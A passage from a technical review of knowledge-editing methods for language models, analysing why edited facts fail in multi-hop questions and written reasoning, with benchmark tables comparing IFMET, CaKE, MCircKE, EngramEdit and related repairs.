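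The gain at the start of the chain is also hard to interpret, because that group includes chains in which every fact has changed. These chains end in an edited fact, where the second edit is likely to help.

### Depth and prompt tested separately

The second edit differs from an ordinary one in its layers and its prompt. Zhang and colleagues changed each of these features separately, on a subset of MQuAKE, editing one instance at a time. In the table, "direct" is the percentage of edits after which the new answer to the direct question was more probable than the old one. "Specificity" is the percentage of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged.

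| Editing procedure | GPT-J: multi-hop | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: specificity | Llama 2 7B: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET only | 15.94 | 88.21 | 78.60 | 16.38 |
| Full IFMET | 28.38 | 99.56 | 69.87 | 28.38 |
| Second edit with a single-hop prompt, deep layers | 17.69 | 100.00 | 77.71 | 19.43 |
| Second edit with a two-hop prompt, shallow layers | 15.07 | 99.56 | 70.31 | 15.28 |
| Second edit not at the last position | 18.12 | 88.21 | 78.60 | 15.72 |
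| Second edit only | 23.14 | 66.59 | 62.61 | 25.76 |

The multi-hop percentages all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 458 questions. On that basis, a single-hop prompt in the deep layers of GPT-J produced 81 correct answers, compared with 73 for PMET and 130 for the full method. Chance could easily explain the 8-answer difference from PMET, but not the 49-answer difference from the full method.

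Editing the deep layers is therefore not enough to fix multi-hop reasoning. Editing them with a single-hop prompt made the model prefer the new answer in every direct question but hardly improved its multi-hop accuracy, so the new fact was stored there but the second hop rarely used it. A mismatched trigger would explain this, since the model's internal state after "The capital city of Spain is" may differ from its state after a question in which it has to infer Spain.

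The two-hop prompt alone isn't enough either. Editing layers 3 to 8 with it gave slightly lower accuracy than PMET. This fits the depth argument, because in those early layers the last position contains little or no information about Spain for the edit to use.

Loss of specificity alone is unlikely to explain IFMET's gain in multi-hop accuracy. An edit that makes "Hartford" more likely everywhere would lead the model to answer some two-hop questions correctly by accident. But the shallow version of the second edit lowered specificity almost as much as full IFMET and did not raise multi-hop accuracy.

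The position of the second edit also matters. When it was not at the last position, GPT-J's scores on direct questions and specificity were identical to PMET's. The new key may have come from the last token of "Barcelona", the subject named in the two-hop prompt. In that case, the edit would be specific to Barcelona and would not affect questions that name Spain.

These results favour a combined explanation, in which an edit must both be in layers that run after the model has inferred Spain and respond to the state the model produces there. The strength of this evidence depends on where the two-hop prompts came from.

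For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues took the 2,615 subjects of the edited facts in MQuAKE and searched Wikidata for facts that have one of these subjects as their object, such as (Barcelona, country, Spain). They kept only facts whose relations appear in MQuAKE and used up to three per relation for each edit. They don't describe removing the first-hop facts that the test questions use. If the Barcelona fact was both collected and used in a test question, the second edit wrote the answer to that question directly into the model. Even if the second edit's prompt named Seville instead, it would share nearly all its wording with the test question.

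One variant, in which Llama 2 wrote its own two-hop prompts, partly addresses this concern. The model wrote between one and five prompts for each edit, and the researchers did not filter them. Multi-hop accuracy was 26.86%, close to the 28.38% with Wikidata prompts. When the researchers edited 100 instances together, accuracy was 22.49% with the model's own prompts and 27.29% with Wikidata prompts, compared with 15.50% for PMET. The method evidently does not depend on carefully selected Wikidata facts. But this variant does not rule out overlap with the test, because a model asked for something in Spain will often name a famous example, which may also appear in the test.

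### Copies of one fact in several layers

He and colleagues tried a repair that needs no two-hop prompts. Their method, *redundant editing*, runs ROME separately on several layers of the original GPT-J, then loads all the edited layers into one model. The model could then retrieve the fact from whichever copy is at the right depth for the question. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions and specificity, both in per cent. Specificity comes from a separate test on 100 CounterFact facts.

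| Edited layers | First-hop edits | Second-hop edits | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 60.8 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 25.4 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 38.8 |
| 5, 9, 13, 17, 20 | 22.5 | 25.3 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Using six copies nearly doubles average accuracy, from 16.1% to 31.6%. The whole gain comes from second-hop edits, where accuracy rises tenfold, while accuracy on first-hop edits falls by five points. The depth argument predicts this pattern, because a deeper copy should help mainly when the model has to infer the edited subject.

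The row for layers 5 and 20 fits this explanation less well. If the early copy served the first hop and the late copy the second, the pair should match the better single layer in both columns. It comes close for first-hop edits, but for second-hop edits it reaches only 6.4%, compared with 10.0% for layer 20 alone. Accuracy rises substantially only with more copies. He and colleagues suggest that several copies work better because an edit in a deeper layer responds to fewer rewordings, so the model benefits from a copy that is just deep enough.

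More copies also make the edit stronger. ROME computes each one as if it were the only one, whereas MEMIT divides the required change among its layers. If $S$ is the set of edited layers, the edits add roughly

$$\sum_{l \in S} g_l(k_l)\,(v_l^* - W_l k_l^*)$$

to the residual stream at a given position, where $g_l(k_l)$ is the share of the write that the key in layer $l$ receives. This ignores the effect of each edit on the layers above it. Suppose the inferred Spain triggers only a quarter of the write in each of six layers. If the writes have similar effects, the total is one and a half full writes, enough to change the answer even though no single copy has a good trigger. Redundant editing could therefore overcome a weak trigger without any layer being at a special depth.

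The same sum explains why the method does so much damage. An unrelated key that receives a fifth of the write in each layer receives more than one full write in total. After six edits, specificity was only 17.0%, so the model usually preferred the new object for subjects the edit should not have affected.

If a model like that answers "Hartford" to the Barcelona question, this is weak evidence that it used Spain to reach the answer. For second-hop edits, accuracy on the unedited first fact also fell, from 74.9% with one copy to 50.1% with six. The model is very unlikely to have become better at working out the country, since it answers direct questions about the country correctly less often.

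However, leakage doesn't explain everything. The five-layer and six-layer versions have almost the same specificity, but their accuracy on second-hop edits is 25.3% and 39.8% respectively. The choice of layers or the strength of the combined write must therefore matter in some other way, unless leakage affects the MQuAKE questions differently from the CounterFact sample. Redundant editing supports the view that the ordinary edit contributes too little at the second hop, but it cannot show whether the cause was the depth of the edit or a weak trigger.

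### Training the model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues designed CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) to address propagation failures and weak signals. It trains the model on small tasks that require using the new fact, as well as on plain statements of it.

Suppose a model is edited to say that a person, X, is a citizen of Japan. One kind of task describes three people wearing different colours, with X in green, and asks which country the person in green is a citizen of. The model has to identify X before it uses the new fact. Another task says that a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, then asks which page mentions X's country. Here the model has to use the new fact before it can find the page.

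The colours and page numbers are arbitrary so that the tasks don't teach real facts that would help in the test. For each edit, a language model generates three examples of each kind from templates. Yao and colleagues then make the edit by training the original model on these examples and the plain statements, using LoRA in its MLPs.

The table gives their results on MQuAKE-CF, in per cent. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA trained without the tasks.

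| Model and method | Single hops | Whole questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 79.0 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, IFMET (re-implementation) | 81.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, AdaLoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, unedited | 75.6 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, LoRA | 93.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, CaKE | 93.5 | 65.4 |

ROME and CaKE differ by less than four points on single hops but by almost 40 on whole questions. Better recall of individual facts cannot explain a difference that large.

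The IFMET row is weak evidence of how well the original IFMET would do on Llama 3. The original code was not available, so Yao and colleagues wrote their own version, which they describe as building on MEMIT, whereas the original used PMET. This version's accuracy on the 8B model also rose from 23.2% to 36.5% on a revised benchmark, while no other method's score changed by more than about three points.

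Comparing CaKE with ROME also mixes the effect of the tasks with the effect of a different training method. The 70B model allows a cleaner comparison, because LoRA and CaKE have nearly the same single-hop accuracy there. CaKE scores 12.2 points higher than LoRA on whole questions, which is probably a better estimate of what the tasks contribute than the 39.7-point gap between CaKE and ROME on the smaller model. Plain LoRA already raised the 70B model well above its unedited score.

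CaKE also improves on the unedited 8B model by 30 points, which is more than removing an obstacle should achieve. Part of this gain comes from better recall. Single-hop accuracy is 79.0% for the unedited model and 90.6% for the CaKE model. If each hop succeeded independently, these rates would give about 50% and 75% accuracy on an equal mix of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The unedited model reached just over half of its predicted accuracy, and the CaKE model reached about three quarters. So the edited model also combines its facts more successfully than the original.

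Much of the benefit of the tasks seems specific to each fact, and two results count against the idea that they taught a general skill of combining facts. The CaKE model scored 67.20% on BIG-Bench Hard, slightly below the unedited model's 67.89%, so its reasoning did not improve generally. And when Yao and colleagues made 100 edits together instead of 10, CaKE's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 34.5%. A general skill should have improved with ten times as many examples to practice on, although interference between edits could have hidden such an improvement.

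It is less clear which obstacle the tasks remove. Yao and colleagues designed the clothes task to put the new fact into the later layers. But the task names X, so the model could recall "Japan" while processing the name and use the colour only to choose among answers it has already recalled. The later layers would then not need to retrieve anything from an inferred subject.

After an edit to Eddie Mathews's citizenship, CaKE produced higher scores at the last position for the bridge entity and the second relation than MEMIT or AlphaEdit did, and it correctly answered "London". This fits the diagnosis of a missing or weak signal. But training on many outputs that mention the new fact could raise those scores anyway, and the scores do not show which change produced the right answer.

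### Choosing which weights to train

By contrast, the basic version of MCircKE (Mechanistic Circuit-based Knowledge Editing) trains only on the single-hop statement of the new fact, without multi-hop examples. Zhao and colleagues first identify the parts of the model that matter for a multi-hop question, using the same edge scores as in their study of GPT-2 Large. They keep the highest-scoring edges (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and train LoRA matrices only in the parts those edges connect.

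These are their results on the revised MQuAKE set of 3,000 instances, in per cent. "Direct" is single-hop accuracy on the edited facts.

| Method | GPT-2 Large: direct | GPT-2 Large: multi-hop | GPT-2 XL: direct | GPT-2 XL: multi-hop | GPT-J: direct | GPT-J: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.0 | 15.0 | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 |
| LoRA | 48.9 | 24.1 | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 |
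| CaKE | 71.7 | 35.0 | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 |
| MCircKE | 64.9 | 50.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| MCircKE with CaKE's tasks | 73.2 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 49.4 | – | – |

MCircKE has higher multi-hop accuracy than CaKE in all three models, even though CaKE recalls slightly more of the facts directly. If the result holds up, training the right weights on a plain statement can be enough, without practice on multi-hop questions. That would support the claim that ordinary edits miss weights that the later step depends on.

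It would also conflict with IFMET's ablation, in which editing deep layers with a single-hop prompt barely helped. But the two methods differ in several ways. IFMET's second edit changes five deep MLP layers, whereas MCircKE can train attention parts as well, at any depth. Training the attention parts may let the new fact reach the later step, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' earlier comparison of training with and without them.

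There is reason to be careful with the MCircKE figures, because some of the correct answers may come from a general preference for the new object. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy was 67.9% on two-hop questions alone and 64.9% on direct questions. A model that always uses the edited fact to answer a two-hop question shouldn't answer it correctly more often than it recalls the fact. The comparison isn't exact, because the direct score also covers facts from longer chains, and a lenient scoring rule might favour the multi-hop questions.

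Adding CaKE's tasks lowered two-hop accuracy in GPT-2 Large to 54.1% but raised four-hop accuracy from 41.5% to 49.3%. One explanation is that the tasks weakened the model's tendency to answer with the new object whenever the subject was active. This would remove some accidentally correct answers to two-hop questions but help with longer chains, where the new object is less often the final answer.

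Zhao and colleagues also use information about the test when they select weights. To find the circuit, they join the original single-hop statements of an instance into a multi-hop prompt. This does not reveal the new answer, but they are choosing the weights for the chain on which they later test the model. Someone editing Spain's capital does not know in advance whether a user will ask about Barcelona or Picasso.

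The advantage over LoRA also does not by itself show that the circuit's location matters. Limiting training to fewer parts can prevent overfitting wherever those parts are, and the LoRA baseline was weak, since GPT-J recalled fewer than half of the edited facts with it. Isolating the effect of location requires comparing the circuit with random sets of parts of the same size.

In ACE (Attribution-Controlled Knowledge Editing), Yang and colleagues also use multi-hop questions to choose where to edit, but they look for neurons. They edit both the layers containing the query neurons, which activate other neurons, and the deeper layers containing the value neurons. They report multi-hop gains over PMET of 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B.

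Leaving out the edits to the query layers reduced ACE's performance by 16.51%, and leaving out the edits to the value layers reduced it by 40.45%. This shows that ACE depends on both sets of layers, but not that the old edit failed because it missed them. The larger loss from the value layers is consistent with the depth argument. However, value neurons are by definition the ones that most directly raise the answer's probability, so leaving out their edits would reduce performance even if editing at the wrong depth had not caused the original failure.

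### Erasing the old fact

KELE lowers the old object's score while writing the new one, to reduce competition from the old fact. It reportedly improves multi-hop accuracy, as we would expect if the old fact had been outweighing the new one.

However, the gain could have another explanation. Lowering the score of "Madrid" and raising the score of "Hartford" both shift the difference between them in favor of "Hartford". An edit that does both is therefore stronger, so it could also overcome a weak trigger.

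Erasure can help only to a limited extent when the trigger fails altogether. Suppose "Madrid" leads "Hartford" by 6 points in the unedited model, an ordinary edit shifts the difference by 10, and erasure adds another 4. If Spain activates only a tenth of this combined write when the model has to infer it, the shift in the Barcelona question is 1.4 points and "Madrid" still scores higher. This assumes that the same key controls both parts of the edit. If it does, erasure should help mainly with first-hop edits, where the question names the edited subject.

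A more direct test of competition would erase the old fact without strengthening the new one. If the edited model already retrieves "Hartford" in the second hop, weakening "Madrid" there should be enough to make it answer "Hartford". If it doesn't retrieve "Hartford", it should answer with some unrelated city. KELE changes both scores together, so we can't infer from an improvement whether the model was already retrieving "Hartford".

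### Unblocking a fact or writing it again

IFMET's ablation gives the clearest evidence on whether a repair gives access to an existing edit. In one version, Zhang and colleagues left out the first edit, so there was no shallow copy of the new fact to unblock. Multi-hop accuracy was 23.14% in GPT-J and 25.76% in Llama 2, well above PMET in both models. This version kept more than half of the gain over PMET in GPT-J and more than three quarters in Llama 2. Most of IFMET's improvement therefore comes from writing the fact again in a form that the second hop can use.

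This version also produced roughly the reverse of activation blockage. GPT-J used the new fact in more multi-hop questions than it did after PMET, but it preferred the new answer in only 66.59% of direct questions and 41.48% of their paraphrases. Training on one kind of question did not reliably make the fact available for the other, so the model seems to access the fact in partly separate ways for direct questions and second hops, whichever the edit targets.

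CaKE could work in a similar way. Training on a task about the person in green may strengthen the path between the new fact and the later step, or it may teach the model to produce "Japan" from a new kind of cue. Because the same training also teaches the fact, the final accuracy is consistent with both explanations. MCircKE avoids multi-hop examples, but its results are ambiguous in the same way because it trains the fact into parts of the model that ROME never changed.

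The repairs therefore only partly support the depth argument. IFMET, ACE and redundant editing all improve accuracy by changing layers above the usual ones, but IFMET's single-hop control shows that changing deeper layers helps only with a matching trigger. The results from CaKE and MCircKE are consistent with a problem in moving information to the later step, but neither method isolates it. The repairs provide the weakest evidence for competition with the old fact, because a stronger edit would explain KELE's gain equally well.

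None of this shows that the original edit stored a usable fact that the model then failed to retrieve at the second hop. Testing that requires keeping the edited weights fixed and changing only how the model processes the question.

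## What happens when the model writes its reasoning out

In the tests so far, the model mostly had to answer immediately. If it is allowed to write "Barcelona is in Spain" first, the second hop should become much easier. Each token the model writes is added to its input and passes through every layer. The word "Spain" therefore enters at the lowest layer, whereas a model answering immediately might represent Spain only from layer 17 upward. The edited layers process that word, and the key they receive should resemble the one used to make the edit. The model then only has to complete "The capital of Spain is", which it can already do.

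If the edit fails because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, or infers it instead of reading it, step-by-step reasoning should let the model retrieve the new fact. If the edit fails because the old fact is stronger, step-by-step reasoning should help less. Longer reasoning could even hurt by giving the model more chances to recall facts that fit Madrid.

### Step-by-step prompting in GPT-J

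Zhang and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J with PMET edits, using the 3,000 MQuAKE instances. Prompting the model to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 11.17% to 17.04% overall, and from 6.52% to 11.91% on questions where the edited fact came last in the chain. But on those questions the model gave the old answer 43.22% of the time, slightly more than the 41.85% without step-by-step prompting.

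The raw figures are hard to interpret because writing out reasoning steps also changes how often the unedited model gives each answer. The table gives percentages for both models with steps. The two "lead" columns show how many percentage points more often the edited model gives the new answer than the unedited model does.

| Position of the edits | New answer, unedited | New answer, PMET | Lead with steps | Lead without steps | Old answer, unedited | Old answer, PMET |
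|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the chain | 5.9 | 19.8 | 13.9 | 6.1 | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Middle | 9.2 | 14.3 | 5.1 | −0.8 | 39.7 | 30.4 |
| End | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.2 | −0.5 | 47.3 | 43.2 |

Without written steps, edits in the middle or at the end of the chain gave no lead over the unedited model. With steps, both give a lead of four to five points. For middle edits, the rate of new answers falls from 16.1% to 14.3%, but the lead grows because the unedited model's rate of giving the new answer by luck falls much further. Writing the reasoning out therefore makes some of these edits usable, as predicted.

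The effect is far smaller, though, than it would be if writing "Spain" fully restored the edit. When the unedited GPT-J writes out its steps, it gives the old answer to 47.3% of the end-of-chain questions. With the edit fully restored, the edited model should give the new answer about as often, or perhaps 40% of the time, allowing for edits that fail even on direct questions.

One reason for the shortfall may be that GPT-J, a 2021 model, doesn't reason well in steps. Writing out steps raises the unedited model's accuracy only from 39.63% to 42.83%. The scores cover only the final answer, so they don't show whether the model wrote down the bridge entity. If it skipped straight to the answer, the result doesn't really test the prediction. Still, the edited model ends on the old answer in 43% of cases, and in those cases it has kept track of the question, either by following the chain to the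 old fact or by using an association such as the one between Barcelona and Madrid.

The model's own wording may also fail to activate the edit. In a written chain, "Spain" comes after worked examples and several sentences of reasoning, and the model may write "whose capital is" instead of "The capital of Spain is". Yan and colleagues found that a long context weakened the trigger, and *ALOE* reports that switching to generated text did too.

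Accuracy also falls as the number of edited facts in a chain increases. With step-by-step prompting, a ROME-edited GPT-J answers 23.8% of the questions with one edited fact, 20.9% with two, 9.0% with three and 2.6% with four. The chains with more edits don't seem to be harder in themselves, because the unedited model's accuracy on their original versions is higher, rising from 37.0% to 48.5%. Each edited fact apparently adds another chance of failure, as expected if every edit has to activate separately in the model's own text.

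IFMET, which adds a second edit in deeper layers, reaches 33.4% on end-of-chain edits without written steps, nearly three times what PMET reaches with them. Adding written steps raises IFMET's score by only 1.8 points on these edits, but by 11.5 points on edits at the start of the chain. If depth were the only obstacle, writing down the bridge entity should have helped PMET about as much as the second edit did. It did not, so either GPT-J often fails to write the entity, or the shallow edit often has no effect even when GPT-J writes it.

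### A trigger made of text

In most models, nobody can tell from the text alone whether an edit has activated. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by editing a different kind of memory, the *conditional memory* in LongCat-Flash-Lite. At each token position, a model with conditional memory looks up learned vectors for the short token sequences (n-grams) that end there and adds them to its computation. The same sequence always retrieves the same vector.

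To edit a fact, the method first finds a change to the memory's output, at the subject's last token, that makes the model predict the new object. It does this for several phrasings at once, then works out how to change the vectors for the n-grams in those phrasings. The method penalizes changes to short or common n-grams more heavily, because many unrelated texts contain them. All other weights stay fixed.

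The Spain edit is the clearest example of the prediction at the start of this section. The changed vectors might belong to "Spain" and "of Spain". The Barcelona question contains neither phrase, so if the model answers at once, the edit cannot affect the answer. If the model writes "the capital of Spain" before answering, the lookup returns the changed vector.

On MQuAKE, after edits from 3,000 cases, EngramEdit was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model answered directly. With step-by-step prompting, it reached nearly three times the accuracy of the best rival method, and it was the most accurate method on two-, three- and four-hop questions.

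Cai and colleagues attribute the gain to intermediate steps activating the updated vectors. That is plausible, but they tested the dependence on those vectors with single facts from CounterFact, not with written-out reasoning. In that test, switching off the vectors that had been changed for a fact made the edit fail almost as thoroughly as switching off every changed vector, while switching off a matched random set made no difference. Repeating the test while the model writes out a MQuAKE chain would show whether writing the step makes the model retrieve the new fact. Part of the lead over rival methods may also come from damage those methods did to the model, since most of them had put thousands of edits into weights that it needs for reasoning.

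On CounterFact, edits usually failed when none of the changed vectors was active. About 2% of unseen paraphrases contained none of the n-grams whose vectors were changed for their fact, and these paraphrases accounted for half of all failures on paraphrases. Given the overall success rate of 97.0%, roughly three in four of them failed, compared with one or two in a hundred of the rest. The other half of the failures happened even though at least one changed vector was active, so activation is not always sufficient.

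### Models that take the new fact back

A model that writes at length can also state the new fact and then withdraw it. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama 3.1 8B model edited with AlphaEdit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked where the tower is, the model first answers "Rome", then contradicts itself and settles on Paris.

They call the share of such answers, as judged by another language model, the *self-refutation rate*. They measured it on single-hop questions, using both a direct question and a prompt that names the old and new answers and asks the model to say more about the subject. On direct questions, the rate for edited Llama models ranged from 4.1% to 29.3%, depending on the editing method. When a failure on either prompt counted, the rate was close to 30% for AlphaEdit and 47.3% for AdaLoRA. The second prompt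 includes the old answer, so the combined figures overstate how often a model would revert to it unprompted.

To rule out damage to the weights from crude editing methods as the cause, the researchers forced an unedited Qwen2.5 7B to begin its answer with the new fact, then let it continue. It took the statement back in 95.6% of cases. The rate fell to 6.6% when the prompt also contained a story explaining the change, for example that the tower was dismantled and moved to Rome under a diplomatic agreement.

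Li and colleagues conclude that self-refutation comes from inserting isolated facts, whatever the method, and that better editing algorithms can therefore help only a little. Their experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because they treat forced output as an ideal edit, and an ideal edit would also supply the new fact in later sentences. Here the weights hold only the old fact, so the model corrects a statement that contradicts what it has stored, which is what we would normally want it to do. The 95.6% figure applies to cases where the new fact is present only in the text.

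On this reading, the edits must usually do more than produce the right first word, because the edited models withdraw the new fact much less often. The story's effect has two possible explanations. The story gives the model a reason for the change, and it also puts the new fact into the prompt, where attention can reach it during every later sentence. A prompt that states the fact without a reason would distinguish between the two explanations.

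Their repair, CODE, trains the model to reason as though it had read the story. The teacher is the unedited model with the story in its prompt, and the student is the same model without the story. After a short round of ordinary training on the teacher's best explanations, the student writes its own answers $y$ to a question $q$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

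where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their predictions for the next token differ. At best, self-refutation fell to 1.8% and multi-hop accuracy reached 83.5%. This fits the idea that the model needs a coherent account of the change. But the student also practises the new fact in its own wording, sentence after sentence, which should cure a trigger that responds only to the original prompt.

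### Models trained to reason at length

Models trained to reason at length check and revise their own statements as they write, which gives an edited model more opportunities to revert to the original fact. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 false facts from each of two data sets and allowed up to 1,024 tokens per answer. One of the methods, IKE, puts the new fact into the prompt with examples and does not change the weights. "Related questions" covers other names for the subject, reversed relations and questions that need a further step. These are the results on ZsRE with one edit at a time, in per cent.

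| Method | Edited question | Paraphrase | Related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| WISE | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| IKE | 94.0 | 97.0 | 38.5 |

In the reasoning model, the weight-editing methods succeed less than half the time even on the exact question used for the edit, so many of the failures on related questions can't be activation blockage. After many edits in a row, AlphaEdit scored 46.0% on edited questions in the reasoning model and 69.5% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Llama had been edited with the whole data set and the reasoning model with only 100 facts, so the gap is probably larger than it looks. On related questions the two models scored nearly the same, at 7.6% and 8.6%.

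He and colleagues report that the edited model often produces the right next token, then "reflects" on outdated knowledge and undoes the edit. They illustrate this with individual cases and give no rate. In one case, the edit makes Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth whose father was Oedipus. The edited model's reasoning goes as follows:

1. It begins with "Dagobert", so the edit has affected the output.
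2. It objects to this with "Wait, no".
3. It states that Eteocles was the son of Clovis I.
4. It concludes that the answer should be Clovis I.

The model has dropped the new fact, but it hasn't returned to the old one. Clovis was a Frankish king, as were several Dagoberts, so the new object seems to have shifted the reasoning from Thebes toward Frankish history. He et al. classify the case as conflicting knowledge, but it is a poor example of an old fact overriding a new one.

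A case they label hallucination fits better. The edit places the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model reconciles this with the original fact by inventing the claim that Hornax is the Latin name for Hercules, and then gives the original, correct answer, "Hercules".

Loss of reasoning ability doesn't explain AlphaEdit's weak results. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the model averaged 53.1% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 53.5% before editing. The same number of ROME edits reduced the average to zero.

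Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, describe the same reversion again. Their ZsRE figures for the reasoning model are identical to those of the earlier benchmark, so they do not count as a replication. What they add is a theory of damage. Hidden states vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small change can be enormous relative to what is normal in a quiet direction. They measure the relative change in direction $k$ as

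$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $c_k$ is the change caused by the edit, $n$ the number of sample inputs and $\sigma_k$ the singular value that reflects how much the states normally vary in that direction. As edits accumulated in MEMIT and ROME models, larger values went with worse scores on related questions (rank correlations of −0.81 and −0.86). For AlphaEdit there was no significant correlation. Damage may therefore explain why ROME and MEMIT models collapse after many edits, but it says little about why an otherwise healthy AlphaEdit model reverts.

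*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways that edits fail in reasoning models that take images as well as text. In *structural collapse*, the edit destroys the format in which the model writes its reasoning. On Vision-R1, fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE left no outputs in the valid format. In *shallow internalisation*, the edit works only for the original query, as when a memory-based method recognises one photograph of a person but not another. In *cognitive dissonance*, the model acknowledges the new fact in its reasoning and then rejects it.

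The researchers' example of the last failure pairs a picture of the central library of Mexico's national university with an edit that calls it Brasenose College, Oxford. The model identifies the building, notes the contradiction and answers from the picture. To count such cases, they scored an answer as correct only if it matched the edit and the written reasoning relied on the new fact. With the new fact in the prompt, Vision-R1 scored 57.2% on new photographs compatible with the edit and 10.8% on those that contradicted it.

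This is clear evidence that written reasoning can reject a fact that is plainly available to the model. It bears only indirectly on the Barcelona question, because the contradiction comes from an image in the input, whereas in an edited text model it would have to come from the model's own memory. The cleanest cases also involve no change to the weights.

### Unedited facts that lead back to the old one

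A model's memory does hold facts that contradict an edit. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama 3 8B. The edit did not change the facts that Harry belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts, which together imply that he attends Hogwarts.

The researchers drew up 100 chains of one to five questions that lead from Harry to Hogwarts. After the edit, the direct test of the new fact succeeded, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to the old answer. They summarise this as over 80% of samples, but all the chains concern this one edited fact. Their full benchmark has 1,406 chains, and its main measure, *indirect fact recovery*, compares each chain before and after the edit:

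$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\,\frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of questions in chain $i$, and $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the products of the probabilities of the original answers before and after editing. A value of 1 means the chain is as strong as it was before editing. The square root gives shorter chains more weight.

For Harry Potter, the score was 0.200 for the single direct question, 0.814 for chains of two and 0.402 for chains of five. Baser and colleagues report 0.780 overall, but their figures by length would give about 0.63 if every chain counts. Across the whole benchmark, AlphaEdit scored 0.509 on Llama 3 8B and 0.496 on Qwen2.5 7B. ROME scored only 0.134 on Llama, but largely because it broke the links. It kept 0.685 of the strength of surrounding facts, compared with 0.890 for AlphaEdit.

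When a chain survives, the model is retrieving facts correctly, since Gryffindor really is a house at Hogwarts and the edit was not meant to change that fact. The results show that an edited model usually retains the facts it could use to overrule the edit, and that a more careful editing method preserves more of them. Because the researchers asked the questions one by one, the results don't show that a model would follow the chain unprompted.

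### An inactive edit or an overruled one

When an edited model ends its written reasoning with the old answer, either the model's own wording did not activate the edit, or the edit activated but other facts outweighed it. We would expect different results under each explanation.

| | Edit does not activate | Edit activates and is overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Typical text | "Barcelona is in Spain, so the answer is Madrid" | "The capital of Spain is Hartford. Wait, no" |
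| Edit's effect on the scores after the written "Spain" | Close to zero | Large |
| Making the step match the editing prompt | Should help | Should help little |
| Changing or explaining the related facts | Should help little | Should help |

By this standard, EngramEdit's paraphrases are the best evidence for inactive edits, because the researchers could check which vectors the text retrieved. GPT-J's small gain from writing out steps is consistent with inactive edits but doesn't prove them. Self-refutation and the "Hornax" case look like overruling, because the new object appears in the text first.

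However, a retraction can also come from an edit that activates only once. To write "Wait, the tower is in Paris", the model has to recall the tower's location a second time, in a new sentence and a longer context. If the edit does not activate there, the old fact returns without having to outweigh the new one. The unedited Qwen model also returns to the old fact after its forced first sentence, and it has no edit to activate. The written trace alone is therefore not enough to tell the two explanations apart, even when it contains the new answer.

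To tell whether an edit is outweighed or inactive at a later step, one would have to compare the edited and unedited models on identical text. For a trace in which the edited model writes "Rome" and then "Paris", one could feed the text to both models and record the scores of the two cities just before each is written. If the edit strongly raises Rome's score relative to Paris's at both points but Paris still scores higher at the second, something else has outweighed the edit. If the effect has vanished by the second point, the edit was inactive there.

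None of the layer-wise results so far settles why an edited fact is not retrieved when the model writes out its reasoning. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* comes closest. It reports that text about the old object brought back the old answer, partly through attention heads near the top of the network. A model that mentions Paris or Gryffindor in its reasoning may produce such text itself, so the edit could be active at the subject's name and the model could still give the old answer at the end of the sentence. But those heads may only have copied the old object from text that the researchers supplied, whereas a model reasoning about Barcelona has to produce "Madrid" before any head can copy it.
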